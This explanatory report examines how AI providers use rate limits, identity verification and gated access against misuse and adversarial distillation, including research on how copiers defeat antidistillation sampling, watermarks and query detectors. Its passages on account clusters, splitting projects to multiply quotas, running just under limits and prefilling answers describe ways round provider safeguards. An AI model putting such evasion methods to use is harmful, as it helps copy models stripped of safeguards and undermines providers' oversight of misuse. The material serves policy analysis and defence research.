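# Rate limits, identity checks and gated access as controls on misuse and copying of AI models

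## What are rate limits and access tiers meant to stop?

AI companies such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) sell the use of their models but seldom hand over the models themselves. A model here is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers questions, writes code and increasingly carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. It stays on the company's servers, and customers send it text and get text back over the internet. Because every request passes through those servers, the company (the provider) can decide who may use the model, how much, and for which kinds of work. A developer who releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run, gives up that control.

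Providers control how their models are used mainly through rate limits, identity checks and gated access. They want to stop people from doing harm with a model and stop rivals from collecting its answers in bulk to train a competing one. The same limits also divide scarce computing capacity among paying customers, so it is harder to tell what any particular limit is for.

### How providers sell access

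A subscriber to an app such as ChatGPT pays a monthly fee for a limited amount of use. Some users can buy credits when they reach the limit, but OpenAI keeps these separate from credits for its API (application programming interface), which lets customers' own software send requests to the model.

API customers mostly pay by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens of English at about 75 words. Customers pay for the tokens they send and the tokens the model writes, including the reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Providers hide this reasoning, called protected reasoning, from users, and it is valuable to people who want to copy a model.

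An account is one person's login. An organization is the customer in the provider's billing system. It has members, a balance and a quota, as OpenAI's *Production best practices* explains, and it can divide its work into projects. An API key is a code that the customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to charge. Anyone who has the key can use the customer's quota, which is one reason OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* forbids sharing keys.

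The effect of rate limits on abuse depends mostly on what they apply to. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* states that the company's limits apply to organizations and projects and "are not individual user allowances". Keys in the same organization therefore share an allowance, so someone who wants more without asking for it has a reason to open more organizations, each with its own allowance. The result is usually called an account cluster, meaning many accounts under one operator that each stay below the limits.

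### One customer, three controls

A rate limit restricts how much a customer can use in a minute or a day, and a usage cap restricts how much they can use in a week or a month. Verification means checking a person's identity, or an organization's legal existence, before the provider grants access. Gated access means that the provider releases a model, or some function of it, only to users it has approved. Providers also sort customers into access tiers, each with its own limits and sometimes its own set of models.

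Ines Varga, a hypothetical customer, runs a three-person firm that tests other companies' software for security holes. She opens an organization with OpenAI and buys $5 of credit with a card, the smallest amount OpenAI sells. This puts her in Build, the lowest paid tier in OpenAI's *Rate limits*. Her software can now send the stronger models 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute, and the firm can use up to $500 worth a month. Once her purchases total $100, she moves to Launch, which has a monthly limit of $5,000. Once they total $500, she reaches Grow, where the limits are $200,000 a month and 40 million tokens a minute.

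These upgrades are automatic. The $500 ceiling on Build will rarely limit a customer who prepays, because anyone who has bought $500 of credit already qualifies for Grow. OpenAI caps an account's balance based on its usage and payment history, so Ines may have to buy credit in instalments. Google is stricter about time. Its top tier for the Gemini API requires $1,000 of spending and 30 days since the first successful payment, and under the published terms, a bigger payment does not shorten the wait.

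So far OpenAI has little more than Ines's email address and payment card. Then she notices that a model she has read about is missing from her list. Spending more may not help, because OpenAI controls model access separately from rate limits. It may instead ask her to verify her business and her identity. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, she must give the business's legal name, its address and, if OpenAI requests it, a tax or registration number. To verify her own identity, she photographs a physical passport or other government identity document and may also have to take a selfie. One person can verify only one account or organization. If OpenAI rejects her, she keeps the access she already had.

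Even after passing the check, a customer may need separate approval for some models and functions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework for grading dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get its most advanced cyber functions. Ines's three-person firm would probably not be among them at the start. She could use the general version in the meantime, but OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work as misuse, and that a task running through the API will then stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A firm that breaks into software with permission should expect more of these false positives than a firm outside the security industry.

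Suppose OpenAI lengthens the list and adds Ines to it. All three controls would then apply to her. She can use a function that most customers can't, OpenAI has her passport and her company's registration on file, and her organization still has a limit on tokens per minute.

### What each kind of abuser needs

The controls are supposed to let Ines through. The people they are supposed to stop want quite different things from a provider, and the largest difference is in volume.

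| Threat | Requests needed | Anonymity | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | Sometimes one conversation; many for spam or fraud | Nearly always | Only for the hardest tasks |
| Bulk harvesting of outputs | Thousands and up | Where the provider's terms forbid the harvest | Seldom |
| Distillation by a competitor | Hundreds of thousands to more than ten million | Yes, if the provider would refuse the competitor by name | Yes |

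Harmful use ranges from fraud to help with a weapon. Over six months, Anthropic (2026) reported disrupting cyber operations by actors that included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and individuals with political motives. Some of the worst harms need very little text. A person who wants a working attack on one particular server, or who is stuck at one step of a dangerous laboratory procedure, may need only one good answer, which would not stand out in an ordinary customer's daily use. Other harms depend on many requests. OpenAI advises developers who build on its API to cap each user's usage because of automated, high-volume misuse, and to take care with features that automate social media posting.

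A harvester collects a model's outputs in bulk. He may sell the text, fill websites with it or train a small model on it. He needs a low price per answer, and an older, cheaper model is often good enough. His individual requests tend to be harmless, so a provider that examines them one at a time finds nothing to object to.

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. Adversarial distillation is done without the permission of the teacher's owner. It is a form of harvesting in which the harvester needs more from the teacher, because the outputs must train a student. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) described three campaigns by rival laboratories, which ranged from about 150,000 exchanges to over 13 million and used roughly 24,000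 fraudulent accounts in all. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, reported billions of tokens across millions of requests in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic counted the exchanges and attributed the accounts itself, but the two reports agree on the order of magnitude.

A competitor also wants to copy the newest model, since copying last year's would gain it little. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of one campaign, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. A competitor needs to hide its identity too. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the laboratories it accused could not have signed up under their own names.

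Volume alone would have forced the copiers to spread out little, if at all. If each of the 13 million exchanges drew 1,000 tokens of output, which is only a guess, the total would be 13 billion tokens. The highest standard limit that Anthropic's *Rate limits* now gives for Claude Opus 5.5 is 2 million output tokens a minute, and at that speed one organization could collect them all in four and a half days. It might well reach that tier's monthly spending cap of $200,000 first, since the cap allows only about a cent and a half per exchange. Limits high enough for a large honest customer therefore also allow a good deal of copying. But one organization drawing at full speed on a narrow range of tasks is easy to notice, and it needs a source of payment.

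Providers give a safety reason for trying to stop copying. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model can learn a teacher model's skills in hacking or biology without the safeguards that make the teacher refuse certain requests. This argument is sound, but providers also want to protect a product that cost them a great deal to build, and that commercial reason would probably be enough by itself.

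### Capacity, spending and abuse in the same number

OpenAI gives three reasons for its rate limits: protecting against abuse, giving all customers fair access, and controlling the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API "in an attempt to overload it or cause disruptions in service." This is an attack on the servers, unrelated to what the model writes or to copying the model. Anthropic says its limits are meant "to mitigate misuse and manage capacity" and also guard customers against spending more than they intended. Google's reasons are much like OpenAI's.

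A single rate limit can serve all of these purposes, and an outsider cannot tell from the number alone which ones it serves. In the lowest of Anthropic's three standard sets of limits, a customer can send 500,000 input tokens a minute to the Claude Fable 5 models and 2 million to Claude Opus 5.5. Fable may take more computing power to run, or Anthropic may want customers it does not know to get less of it, or both may be true. Anthropic's table does not give a reason for the difference.

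Raising limits for the customers who pay most would be strange if the limits existed chiefly to prevent copying, because a competitor with a large budget looks like an excellent customer in billing records. In some products, the limit mainly marks the point at which the price changes. OpenAI has described a system that switches a user from a free allowance to paid credits within the same request. Its engineers summed up the change as a move from asking "is this allowed?" to asking "how much is allowed, and from where?"

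A few limits have a clear purpose. Anthropic may start new organizations in an Evaluation tier, below its standard limits, and says this is part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. Google's 30-day wait seems to have a similar purpose, since a waiting period does little to ration computing capacity among customers who can already pay. A limit that loosens with an account's history is more likely to be meant to prevent abuse than one that loosens only with its spending, though this is a rough test because providers combine the two criteria.

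### Block, slow, charge, trace

Whatever the provider intends, a control can block abusers, slow them down, raise their costs, or make them traceable. These effects differ from one abuser to another.

Gated access comes closest to blocking people outright, provided that they cannot borrow or steal an approved customer's key. Volume caps block almost nobody, but they do slow people down. The delay hurts a competitor trying to copy a model that its owner will replace within months, but it does not affect someone who needs only one answer. The competitor can also shorten the delay by using more accounts, since twice as many accounts can collect the same outputs in half the time.

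The remaining obstacle is the price of accounts. An account that requires only a card and $5 is cheap. One that requires a passport not previously used for verification costs more, and one that requires a registered company costs more still. Verification can therefore be a nuisance to a single criminal and a serious expense to an operator who needs a thousand identities, though it may not stop either of them.

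Traceability helps a provider respond after misuse has happened. If the provider can connect a request to a person, it can ban the person instead of the email address, link that person's accounts to one another, warn other providers or go to the police. Anthropic linked accounts in one campaign through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Even a plain volume limit helps, because the provider can watch for accounts that reach it. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. Banning accounts can also make tracing harder. When Anthropic banned accounts in these campaigns, new ones took their place, and each ban removed an account whose behaviour Anthropic had already learned to recognize. How easily the operator could replace an account depended on how much proof of identity the provider demanded at sign-up.

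## How does a volume limit work, and what can it see?

A volume limit is a counter with a rule for refilling it. For its API, Anthropic uses the token bucket, a method from computer networking that gives each sender a fixed share of a connection. The tokens in the bucket are permits to send something, not the pieces of text that models read and write, so "permits" is a clearer word for them.

### The token bucket

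For each sender, the system stores a number, called a bucket, that counts the permits the sender has left. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a textbook on computer networks, describes a version in which the bucket gains permits at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of B. Each request uses one permit. If a request arrives when the bucket is empty, the system can make it wait or reject it. Anthropic rejects it and sends the customer's software a 429 error, usually with the number of seconds to wait before trying again.

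The textbook's example is a bucket that holds four permits and gains a third of a permit every millisecond. Six packets of data arrive one millisecond apart. The first five pass because the bucket started full and refilled a little between packets. The sixth fails because the bucket then contains only two-thirds of a permit. From then on, the sender can get one packet through every three milliseconds, however many it tries to send.

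At most B + r·t requests can pass in any period of length t, because the bucket starts with at most B permits, gains at most r·t more, and loses one with each request. Permits that arrive when the bucket is full are lost, so a sender can reach this maximum only by never leaving the bucket full. A sender who takes a long break can't recover the permits lost during it.

With a limit of 60 requests a minute and a bucket that holds 60, the bucket refills at one request a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 86,460 requests can pass on the first day and 86,400 on each day after that. The bucket's capacity matters for the provider's servers, which a sudden burst could overload, but it adds less than a tenth of a percent to the first day's total, so it makes little difference to somebody collecting answers around the clock. Anthropic warns that it may enforce 60 requests a minute as one request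 a second, which amounts to a bucket with room for about one request. That would affect customers whose software sends requests in clumps, but not somebody collecting answers at a steady pace.

The smallest campaign in Anthropic's report on distillation involved 150,000 exchanges, which would take 41 hours and 40 minutes through that single account. The largest involved 13 million, which would take five months. So this kind of limit can seriously hinder a very large campaign and still let a smaller one finish in under two days.

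A provider could add a weekly cap, but it would have trouble choosing the number. A firm whose staff send 60 requests a minute through a forty-hour week sends 144,000 requests, almost as many as the smallest campaign. A weekly cap of 150,000 would not affect the firm or delay the copier. A cap of 100,000 would cut the firm off around midday every Thursday, so it would lose a day and a half of work each week. If the copier started just after a reset, it would reach the cap in 28 hours, wait for the next week and finish half a day into it, a one-time delay of about six days.

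### What providers count, and for whom

Real limits are much higher than 60 requests a minute, and providers apply several at once. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, separately for each model or group of models, and monthly spending for the whole organization. OpenAI also has daily limits on requests and tokens. A customer can use the service only until it reaches the first of these limits.

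Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5 are 4,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute. That averages 100 output tokens, or about 75 words, per request, so anyone who wants longer answers will reach the token limit first. At 1,000 tokens per answer, one organization can collect 400 answers a minute, or 150,000 in six and a quarter hours. The $500 monthly spending cap on Anthropic's Start tier would probably stop the collection sooner, because spread over 150,000 answers it allows only a third of a cent each. The Scale tier's cap is $200,000, which would be enough to collect them all.

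Output tokens are the best of these measures for catching a copier, because the outputs are what he wants. Input tokens are a looser measure. Anthropic doesn't count text it reads from a cache, meaning text the customer sent earlier and the system stored. In Anthropic's own example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute who draws 80 percent of the input from the cache can send 10 million a minute. OpenAI counts more strictly in one respect. If the maximum answer length the customer has set exceeds OpenAI's estimate of the request's size, OpenAI counts that maximum against the limit, even when the answer turns out to be short.

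Both companies also accept work in bulk, under different limits. Anthropic's lowest standard limits let a customer put 100,000 requests in one batch and have 200,000 waiting at a time, so a copier could submit all 150,000 questions in two batches and collect the answers later. Batches are also exempt from Anthropic's ramp limits, which restrict how quickly a customer's usage can grow from minute to minute. OpenAI has a similar ramp rule, under which customers using more than 1 million input tokens a minute should increase their traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. A customer following that advice could still multiply its traffic more than tenfold in an hour and a half.

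What a volume limit applies to matters as much as its size. A limit on each API key would be nearly useless, because a customer can create more keys in seconds. Anthropic applies its limits to the organization, and Google applies its rate limits to the project, a subdivision of a customer's account. In *Are the Gemini API limits per project/account or per key?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply to Hardev_Sra recommends creating separate projects to get separate quotas. That would be an easy way around the limits if Google didn't also cap monthly spending across the whole billing account, a change it announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

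Google also limits spending per ten minutes. The table combines Google's published spending rates with the monthly caps in a copy of its billing page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) made in June. The last column is simple division.

| Google tier | To qualify | Monthly cap | Spending per 10 minutes | Time to reach the cap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Link a billing account | $250 | $10 | About 4 hours |
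| Tier 2 | Pay $100, wait 3 days | $2,000 | $50 | Under 7 hours |
| Tier 3 | Pay $1,000, wait 30 days | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 | 17 hours to 3½ days or more |

In every tier, a customer running at full speed uses up the month's allowance within days. The monthly cap is therefore the main limit on how much a harvester can collect, while the ten-minute limit protects the servers and saves customers from expensive mistakes.

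### Limits that rise with spending

These caps rise as the customer pays more. Providers do this because someone with a stolen card, or a plan to run up a bill and disappear, is unlikely to build a long record of successful payments, and a low starting limit keeps the loss from such a customer small.

A competitor with a budget easily passes the same test, because the qualifying payment goes toward usage. OpenAI, for instance, counts what a customer has paid for credit, which the customer can then spend on tokens. A copier would have bought those tokens anyway, so the requirement adds nothing to the cost of collecting the model's outputs.

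Google has lowered its spending thresholds and made upgrades automatic so that "users with a strong payment history" can get higher quotas more easily. Anthropic assigns organizations to tiers based on usage history and account standing, and its monthly cap rises from $1,000 on the Build tier to $200,000 on Scale.

The waiting periods are a better filter, though a weak one. Thirty days is a long wait for someone who wants to copy a model before its successor comes out, but they can open the account in advance.

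### Flat-price subscriptions

App subscribers pay the same each month however much of their allowance they use, so the provider can afford to sell large allowances cheaply as long as most people leave much of theirs unused. Software that works by itself makes this pricing harder to sustain. A person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent, which uses a model to write and test software with little supervision, can generate thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

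In 2025 one person used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Anthropic's models on a single $200 subscription, as Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* reported from the company's announcement. Even at $20,000, the bottom of that range, the subscription cost one cent per dollar of use. The subscriber could have resold that use at a tenth of its price for $2,000. This was an extreme case, but some subscribers did sell access to their logins to help pay for the more expensive plans, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic*, a repost of a PCMag article.

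In an email to subscribers, which thebestmoshe reposted on the forum Hacker News in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic announced that from August 28, 2025 it would keep its five-hour limit and add two weekly ones, an overall limit and a separate limit for Claude Opus 4, then its most expensive model. It expected the change to affect fewer than 5 percent of users. It attributed the new limits to account sharing, the resale of access and "advanced usage patterns like running Claude 24/7 in the background", which it said were straining capacity for everybody. The email does not mention harmful use of the model or copying by rivals.

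The numbers fit that explanation. Anthropic told most subscribers to the $100 plan to expect 140 to 280 hours a week of Claude Sonnet 4, its mid-range model, and 15 to 35 hours of Opus 4. The bottom of the Sonnet range allowed one session to run for 20 hours a day, and the top exceeded the 168 hours in a week, so a subscriber could reach it only by running sessions in parallel. The Sonnet cap therefore mostly affected people running several sessions at once, whether one enthusiast or a group sharing a login. The Opus cap was much tighter, as one would expect if the purpose was to save computing power.

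Anthropic has adjusted the caps several times since. In May 2026 it moved outside agent tools, which subscribers had been running on their plans, to a separate monthly credit. In August it announced a permanent 25 percent increase in the weekly limits of Claude Code, its coding agent. The increase replaced a temporary one of 50 percent, so the limits actually fell by 17 percent, as the post quoted by Reece (2026) acknowledged. At the end of October, Anthropic renamed its $200 plan Ultra and removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts, leaving the weekly allowance unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026), says verification relies on information such as account and payment history, so it has little to do with passports.

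Most paid plans now have a limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. Use of the Claude website, the desktop app and Claude Code draws on the same allowance, according to Anthropic. Max and Ultra also have a separate weekly limit for the Fable models. The weekly allowance is five times Pro's on Max and ten times Pro's on Ultra, roughly in proportion to price, so an Ultra subscriber gains speed from the October change and can use up the week's allowance in one long stretch.

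The five-hour limit refills all at once, five hours after the first message, whereas a token bucket refills gradually. A subscriber can therefore send one message, wait almost five hours, use up the allowance and then immediately use up the next one. Because of the weekly limit, they gain little by doing this.

Subscribers who want more can turn on usage credits, which Anthropic bills at standard API rates, according to its *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. The discount therefore applies only within the allowance. Anthropic expresses the larger allowances as multiples of Pro's, so outsiders can't calculate the current discount from the published terms. Competition keeps increasing the discount. OpenAI doubled the allowances on several of its plans the day before Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for Ultra, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026),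 another Chinese report. As long as a full allowance costs less than the same tokens through the API, people have a reason to share accounts and sell access to them.

### What a counter leaves out

To apply any of these limits, the provider needs to know which customer sent a request, which model it was for and how large it was, but not why it was sent. Ines Varga's firm, looking for holes in a client's server with the client's permission, could send the same requests and use the same number of tokens as a criminal looking for holes in that server. A student's question also counts the same toward a limit as an identical question from a laboratory that wants the answer as training data. Providers can read the requests or analyze them with other software, but that is a separate control.

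Staying under a limit is easy because Anthropic and OpenAI tell customers with each response how many requests and tokens they have left and when the allowance will refill. Honest developers need this information to keep their products running, but a harvester can use it to run just below the limit all day without causing an error.

The provider also cannot tell from a count how many people are using an account. Three people sharing a login and one developer running three sessions can produce the same total, which may be why Anthropic set a cap for all its subscribers in 2025 instead of dealing only with the sharers. One person using several accounts is a worse problem for the provider. Google can add up a customer's spending across projects that share a billing account. If the customer opens a second billing account with a different card, the two totals stay separate unless Google finds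 another reason to connect them.

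## How many queries does it take to copy a model?

Copying a model may take anything from about a thousand answers to many millions, depending mostly on how much the copier wants to copy and how capable their own model already is. The same weekly cap could therefore delay one copier for months and another for less than an hour.

### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its own small model that fixes bugs in Python programs. It downloads an open-weight model to use as the student, then needs examples of bugs with good fixes.

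A developer copying a model starts by choosing prompts. It can, for example, take broken programs from public collections of code, or write a few and ask the teacher model to invent more like them. The prompts largely determine what the student model will learn. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how much.

The company's software then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. Some will be wrong, so the company runs each repaired program and throws away the ones that still fail, along with duplicates and answers that break off halfway. It does this filtering on its own computers, where the provider can't see it.

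The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The student is given a prompt, and for each token of the teacher's answer, the training software slightly adjusts the student's parameters to make that token more probable. After enough examples, the student tends to repair programs as the teacher would, including programs outside those examples.

The company can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several repairs for each bug, the teacher scores them, and further training makes the student more likely to write repairs like those that scored well. This is a form of reinforcement learning. OpenAI says a model can learn from another model's judgments about which answers are better and why.

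A limit on output tokens is a good way to slow somebody who is collecting a model's text, but it does very little to slow somebody who is using the model to grade, because grading uses mostly input tokens. If the student makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 bugs and the company repeats this five times, the teacher has 400,000 attempts to grade. With 1,000 tokens per attempt and ten tokens per score, that is 400 million tokens of input but only 4 million of output. At Anthropic's lowest standard limits for Claude Opus 5.5, the output would take ten minutes and the input three hours and 20 minutes.

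DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has carried out most of this process openly with its own model as the teacher. According to *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026), in January 2025 it generated about 800,000 worked solutions with its reasoning model R1 and filtered them for correctness and readability. It then used them to fine-tune open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, without reinforcement learning. The 800,000 solutions are a useful reference point for copying reasoning skill in general, though DeepSeek may have used more than it needed, since it needed only computing time to generate answers with its own model.

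### What the student does not get

Distilling a teacher model produces a separate student model, which has its own weights (trained parameters) and may be a hundred times smaller. The student can do some of the same things as the teacher, mostly on tasks like the ones in the prompts, whereas somebody who stole the teacher's weights would have all its abilities.

A student model may not pick up the teacher's behavior outside the topics it was trained on. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, trained American open-weight models on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on topics sensitive in China than on matched controls. The students got better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American model they started from. The training was about finance, so the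 students probably saw few examples of the censorship. For the same reason, a copier who asks only harmless questions may get a student with few of the teacher's refusals.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers, and it scored the same in financial reasoning as the one that learned from DeepSeek. They work for CTGT, which released its finance model along with the study and so has an interest in showing that a cheap model can do the job. But if the result holds up elsewhere, a model can learn some narrow skills without a teacher, and a cap on queries to the teacher cannot stop anybody from training a model in those skills.

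### When a model could be solved like an equation

In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that they could copy models from several companies' prediction services by querying their APIs. The simplest of these models, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability. Anyone who sees the exact probability can reverse the conversion and get a linear equation in the weights and constant. A model with 100 inputs has 100 weights and one constant, so 101 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all of them.

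Nobody can recover a whole language model through queries, because it has billions of parameters and usually returns only text. But in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 in queries. They used the token probabilities that the API returned with the text, and many providers have since restricted access to these probabilities.

There is no such exact count for copying behaviour through text, and early estimates of the number of examples needed were low. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LIMA, a model of 65 billion parameters, on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In their tests, people rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues got strong results in competition mathematics using 1,000 questions with reasoning collected from one of Google's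 models.

Both teams started with large models that had already learned a great deal. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text, and that the examples mainly teach it which of its abilities to use and how to present the answer. In later work on a model of 7 billion parameters, training sets of hundreds of thousands of examples generally gave better scores in mathematics, coding and science than sets of about a thousand. So a thousand good examples can be enough to bring out a skill that the student nearly has, but a weaker student needs many more.

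### Query budget, data budget, interface

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes a copier by three quantities, written (Q, D, P): the number of queries, how many different questions he has, and what the API lets him do with them. The number of queries alone leaves out the last two, which also matter to a copier.

The query budget, Q, is the total number of requests the copier can make to the teacher. The data budget, D, is the number of different prompts the copier has. The interface profile, P, covers what the copier can send, what the provider does to an answer before returning it, and what comes back. For example, some APIs let the customer write the first words of the model's answer (prefilling), and some providers replace the model's reasoning with a summary.

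If Q is larger than D, the copier can ask the same question several times and keep the best answer. If Q is smaller, he has to decide which questions to leave out. Libon and colleagues count everything he does on his own computers, including filtering and training, as free. This understates the cost of training a large student model, but the provider can't control that cost.

Rate limits and usage caps restrict only Q. A copier who opens ten more accounts can make more requests, but he doesn't gain any good questions. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk, so in a new field D may limit him more than any cap does. Q matters more in fields with large public collections of questions, such as school mathematics or programming exercises.

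### Spoiling the answers

Libon and colleagues tested how much Q and P matter with antidistillation sampling, a method for making a teacher's answers less useful as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method a year earlier. A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one. The method raises the probability of tokens that would harm a student trained on them.

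The provider finds such tokens using a small stand-in student. It shifts the stand-in's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task, then checks which tokens become more likely. Training a student on those tokens should push it in the same direction. A setting called λ (lambda) controls how strongly the provider favours these tokens. At zero the teacher writes normally, and higher values make its answers worse for both the copier and paying customers.

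In a talk, also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of the method's inventors gave an example in which the teacher still got 80 percent of the problems right, while the student's accuracy fell from 62 percent to about 45 percent. Most of the teacher's reasoning looked sensible, with an occasional oddity such as a snippet of computer code in the middle of a word problem about schoolchildren and money. The speaker said he was sure people could get around the method.

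Libon and colleagues tried to do so in the original setting. They used 5,231 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. They focused on five settings of λ at which the teacher still solved at least 70 percent of the problems.

The first copier had one query per problem, so Q and D were both 5,231. The spoiled answers often repeated themselves, so he deleted the repetitions before training. This took no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence, and it recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. Under the defence's stronger settings, the student had originally done worse than a model with no distillation. After the cleaning, it did better than that model at all five settings. Spending part of the same budget on second tries at problems the teacher had got wrong added little, because each second try meant skipping another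 problem.

With twice as many queries (10,462) for the same 5,231 problems, the copier recovered almost all the lost accuracy at the three mildest of the five settings. At 60 requests a minute, the extra queries would have taken about an hour and a half.

The stronger settings required more queries, but they also made the teacher worse for every user. An honest customer who gets a wrong answer asks again. If each try had an independent 70 percent chance of success, a customer would need an average of 1.43 tries per problem, or about 7,500 queries for the whole set. The real number is higher because some problems are harder than others. Libon and colleagues gave the copier as many tries as an honest customer would need, and at the stronger settings the student recovered nearly all its accuracy. A query cap low enough to prevent this would also have stopped honest customers from getting their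 answers.

Finally, they let the copier prefill every answer with the word "First", and the student gained about 5 more percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, it nearly matched a student trained on unspoiled answers at all five settings. Beginning an answer with an ordinary word seems to make the rest less erratic. Anthropic stopped offering prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offers it.

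This is one defence, tested on small models and easy mathematics. The copier always knew which problems to ask about again because GSM8K comes with the correct answers. For tasks without an answer key, such as legal advice or essays, he would need another way to judge the answers, perhaps by asking the teacher to grade them, which would use more queries. However, Libon and colleagues did not look for the strongest attack, so a determined copier might do better than theirs.

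Asking again works because the teacher's answer varies from one try to the next. In *Caliber*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how many repeated queries a copier needs in a simpler case, where an API returns a numerical score for each possible answer. The provider adds random noise to the scores, and the copier averages repeated readings to reduce it. Averaging M readings divides the variance of the noise, a measure of its size, by M. If the noise has variance v and the copier can tolerate a variance of u, he needs at least v/u queries per question. If the variance is ten times what he can tolerate, he needs at least 100,000 queries for 10,000 questions.

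The provider can also make the noise depend on the question, so that the same question always returns the same wrong scores. Repeating a question then doesn't help the copier, who has to find differently worded questions that mean nearly the same thing. But this calculation concerns one question at a time, while a student model learns from all the questions together and may average out some of the noise. Wang and colleagues say that a lower bound on the number of queries needed to copy a model remains an open problem. The existing numbers are the query counts that were enough in particular experiments, and a cleverer copier may need fewer.

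### When more answers stop helping

Libon and colleagues' student models improved with more queries. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, found no such pattern. They compared six ways of copying a model and ten defences, using open-weight models so that they could control both sides. In the comparison of copying methods, the teacher was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the student an 8-billion-parameter one. Prompts came from twelve public sources, including chat logs, mathematics problems and science questions.

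With 1,000 queries, the simplest method, which trains the student on the teacher's answers, averaged 61.1 percent on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. None of the more complex methods did noticeably better, and one that trained the student against a second model acting as a critic scored 55.8 percent. A method that kept only the parsed answer from each reply also scored 61.1 percent. Its student's writing resembled the teacher's far less, so a copier can gain the skill without copying the style.

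Liu and colleagues tested four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The plain method scored about the same at each budget. With more queries, the method that trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own improved slightly, and the other two got worse. At 10,000 queries, students trained with the plain and preference methods also wrote more repetitively and less like the teacher.

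The two experiments measured different things. In Libon and colleagues' experiment, the copier received spoiled answers and used additional queries to replace them with better ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the answers were good from the start, and additional queries brought more of the same kind. Liu's student model had also already been trained to follow instructions, so it may not have had much left to learn from a mix of general questions. Training it on a difficult skill it lacked would probably have produced a different curve. Even the largest budget, 10,000 queries, was a fifteenth of the smallest campaign that Anthropic has described, so these results are better evidence about small-scale copying than about a competitor's attempt to catch up with a frontier model.

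Liu and colleagues tested the defences on a different pair of models, a Qwen teacher with 72 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion, and the results were mixed.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Result across copying methods |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiling answers | 3 | Antidistillation sampling hurt one method and barely affected two others. Rewriting the teacher's reasoning lowered scores more consistently, but only modestly |
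| Spotting suspicious queries | 3 | Two detectors recognized a method that generates its own questions. Questions from a fixed public pool looked much like ordinary use |
| Hidden marks that a student should inherit | 3 | Detectors often found no mark in the student, or a misleading one |
| Testing a finished model for its ancestry | 1 | Worked on one method and not on two others |

None of the ten defenses gave strong protection against every copying method, though rewriting the reasoning came closest. The failure to spot ordinary-looking questions matters most for volume limits, because a provider that cannot recognize copiers by their questions has to count the questions instead. When the copier tried to remove the hidden marks by translating the answers into French and back, the student model's accuracy fell to between 49 and 51 percent, compared with 58 percent for a student trained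 on clean answers.

### What hidden reasoning adds

Someone copying a model through a commercial API usually sees its answers and perhaps a summary of its reasoning. OpenAI studied how much the full reasoning would help. It trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that a customer would normally see. The other learned from the exact reasoning.

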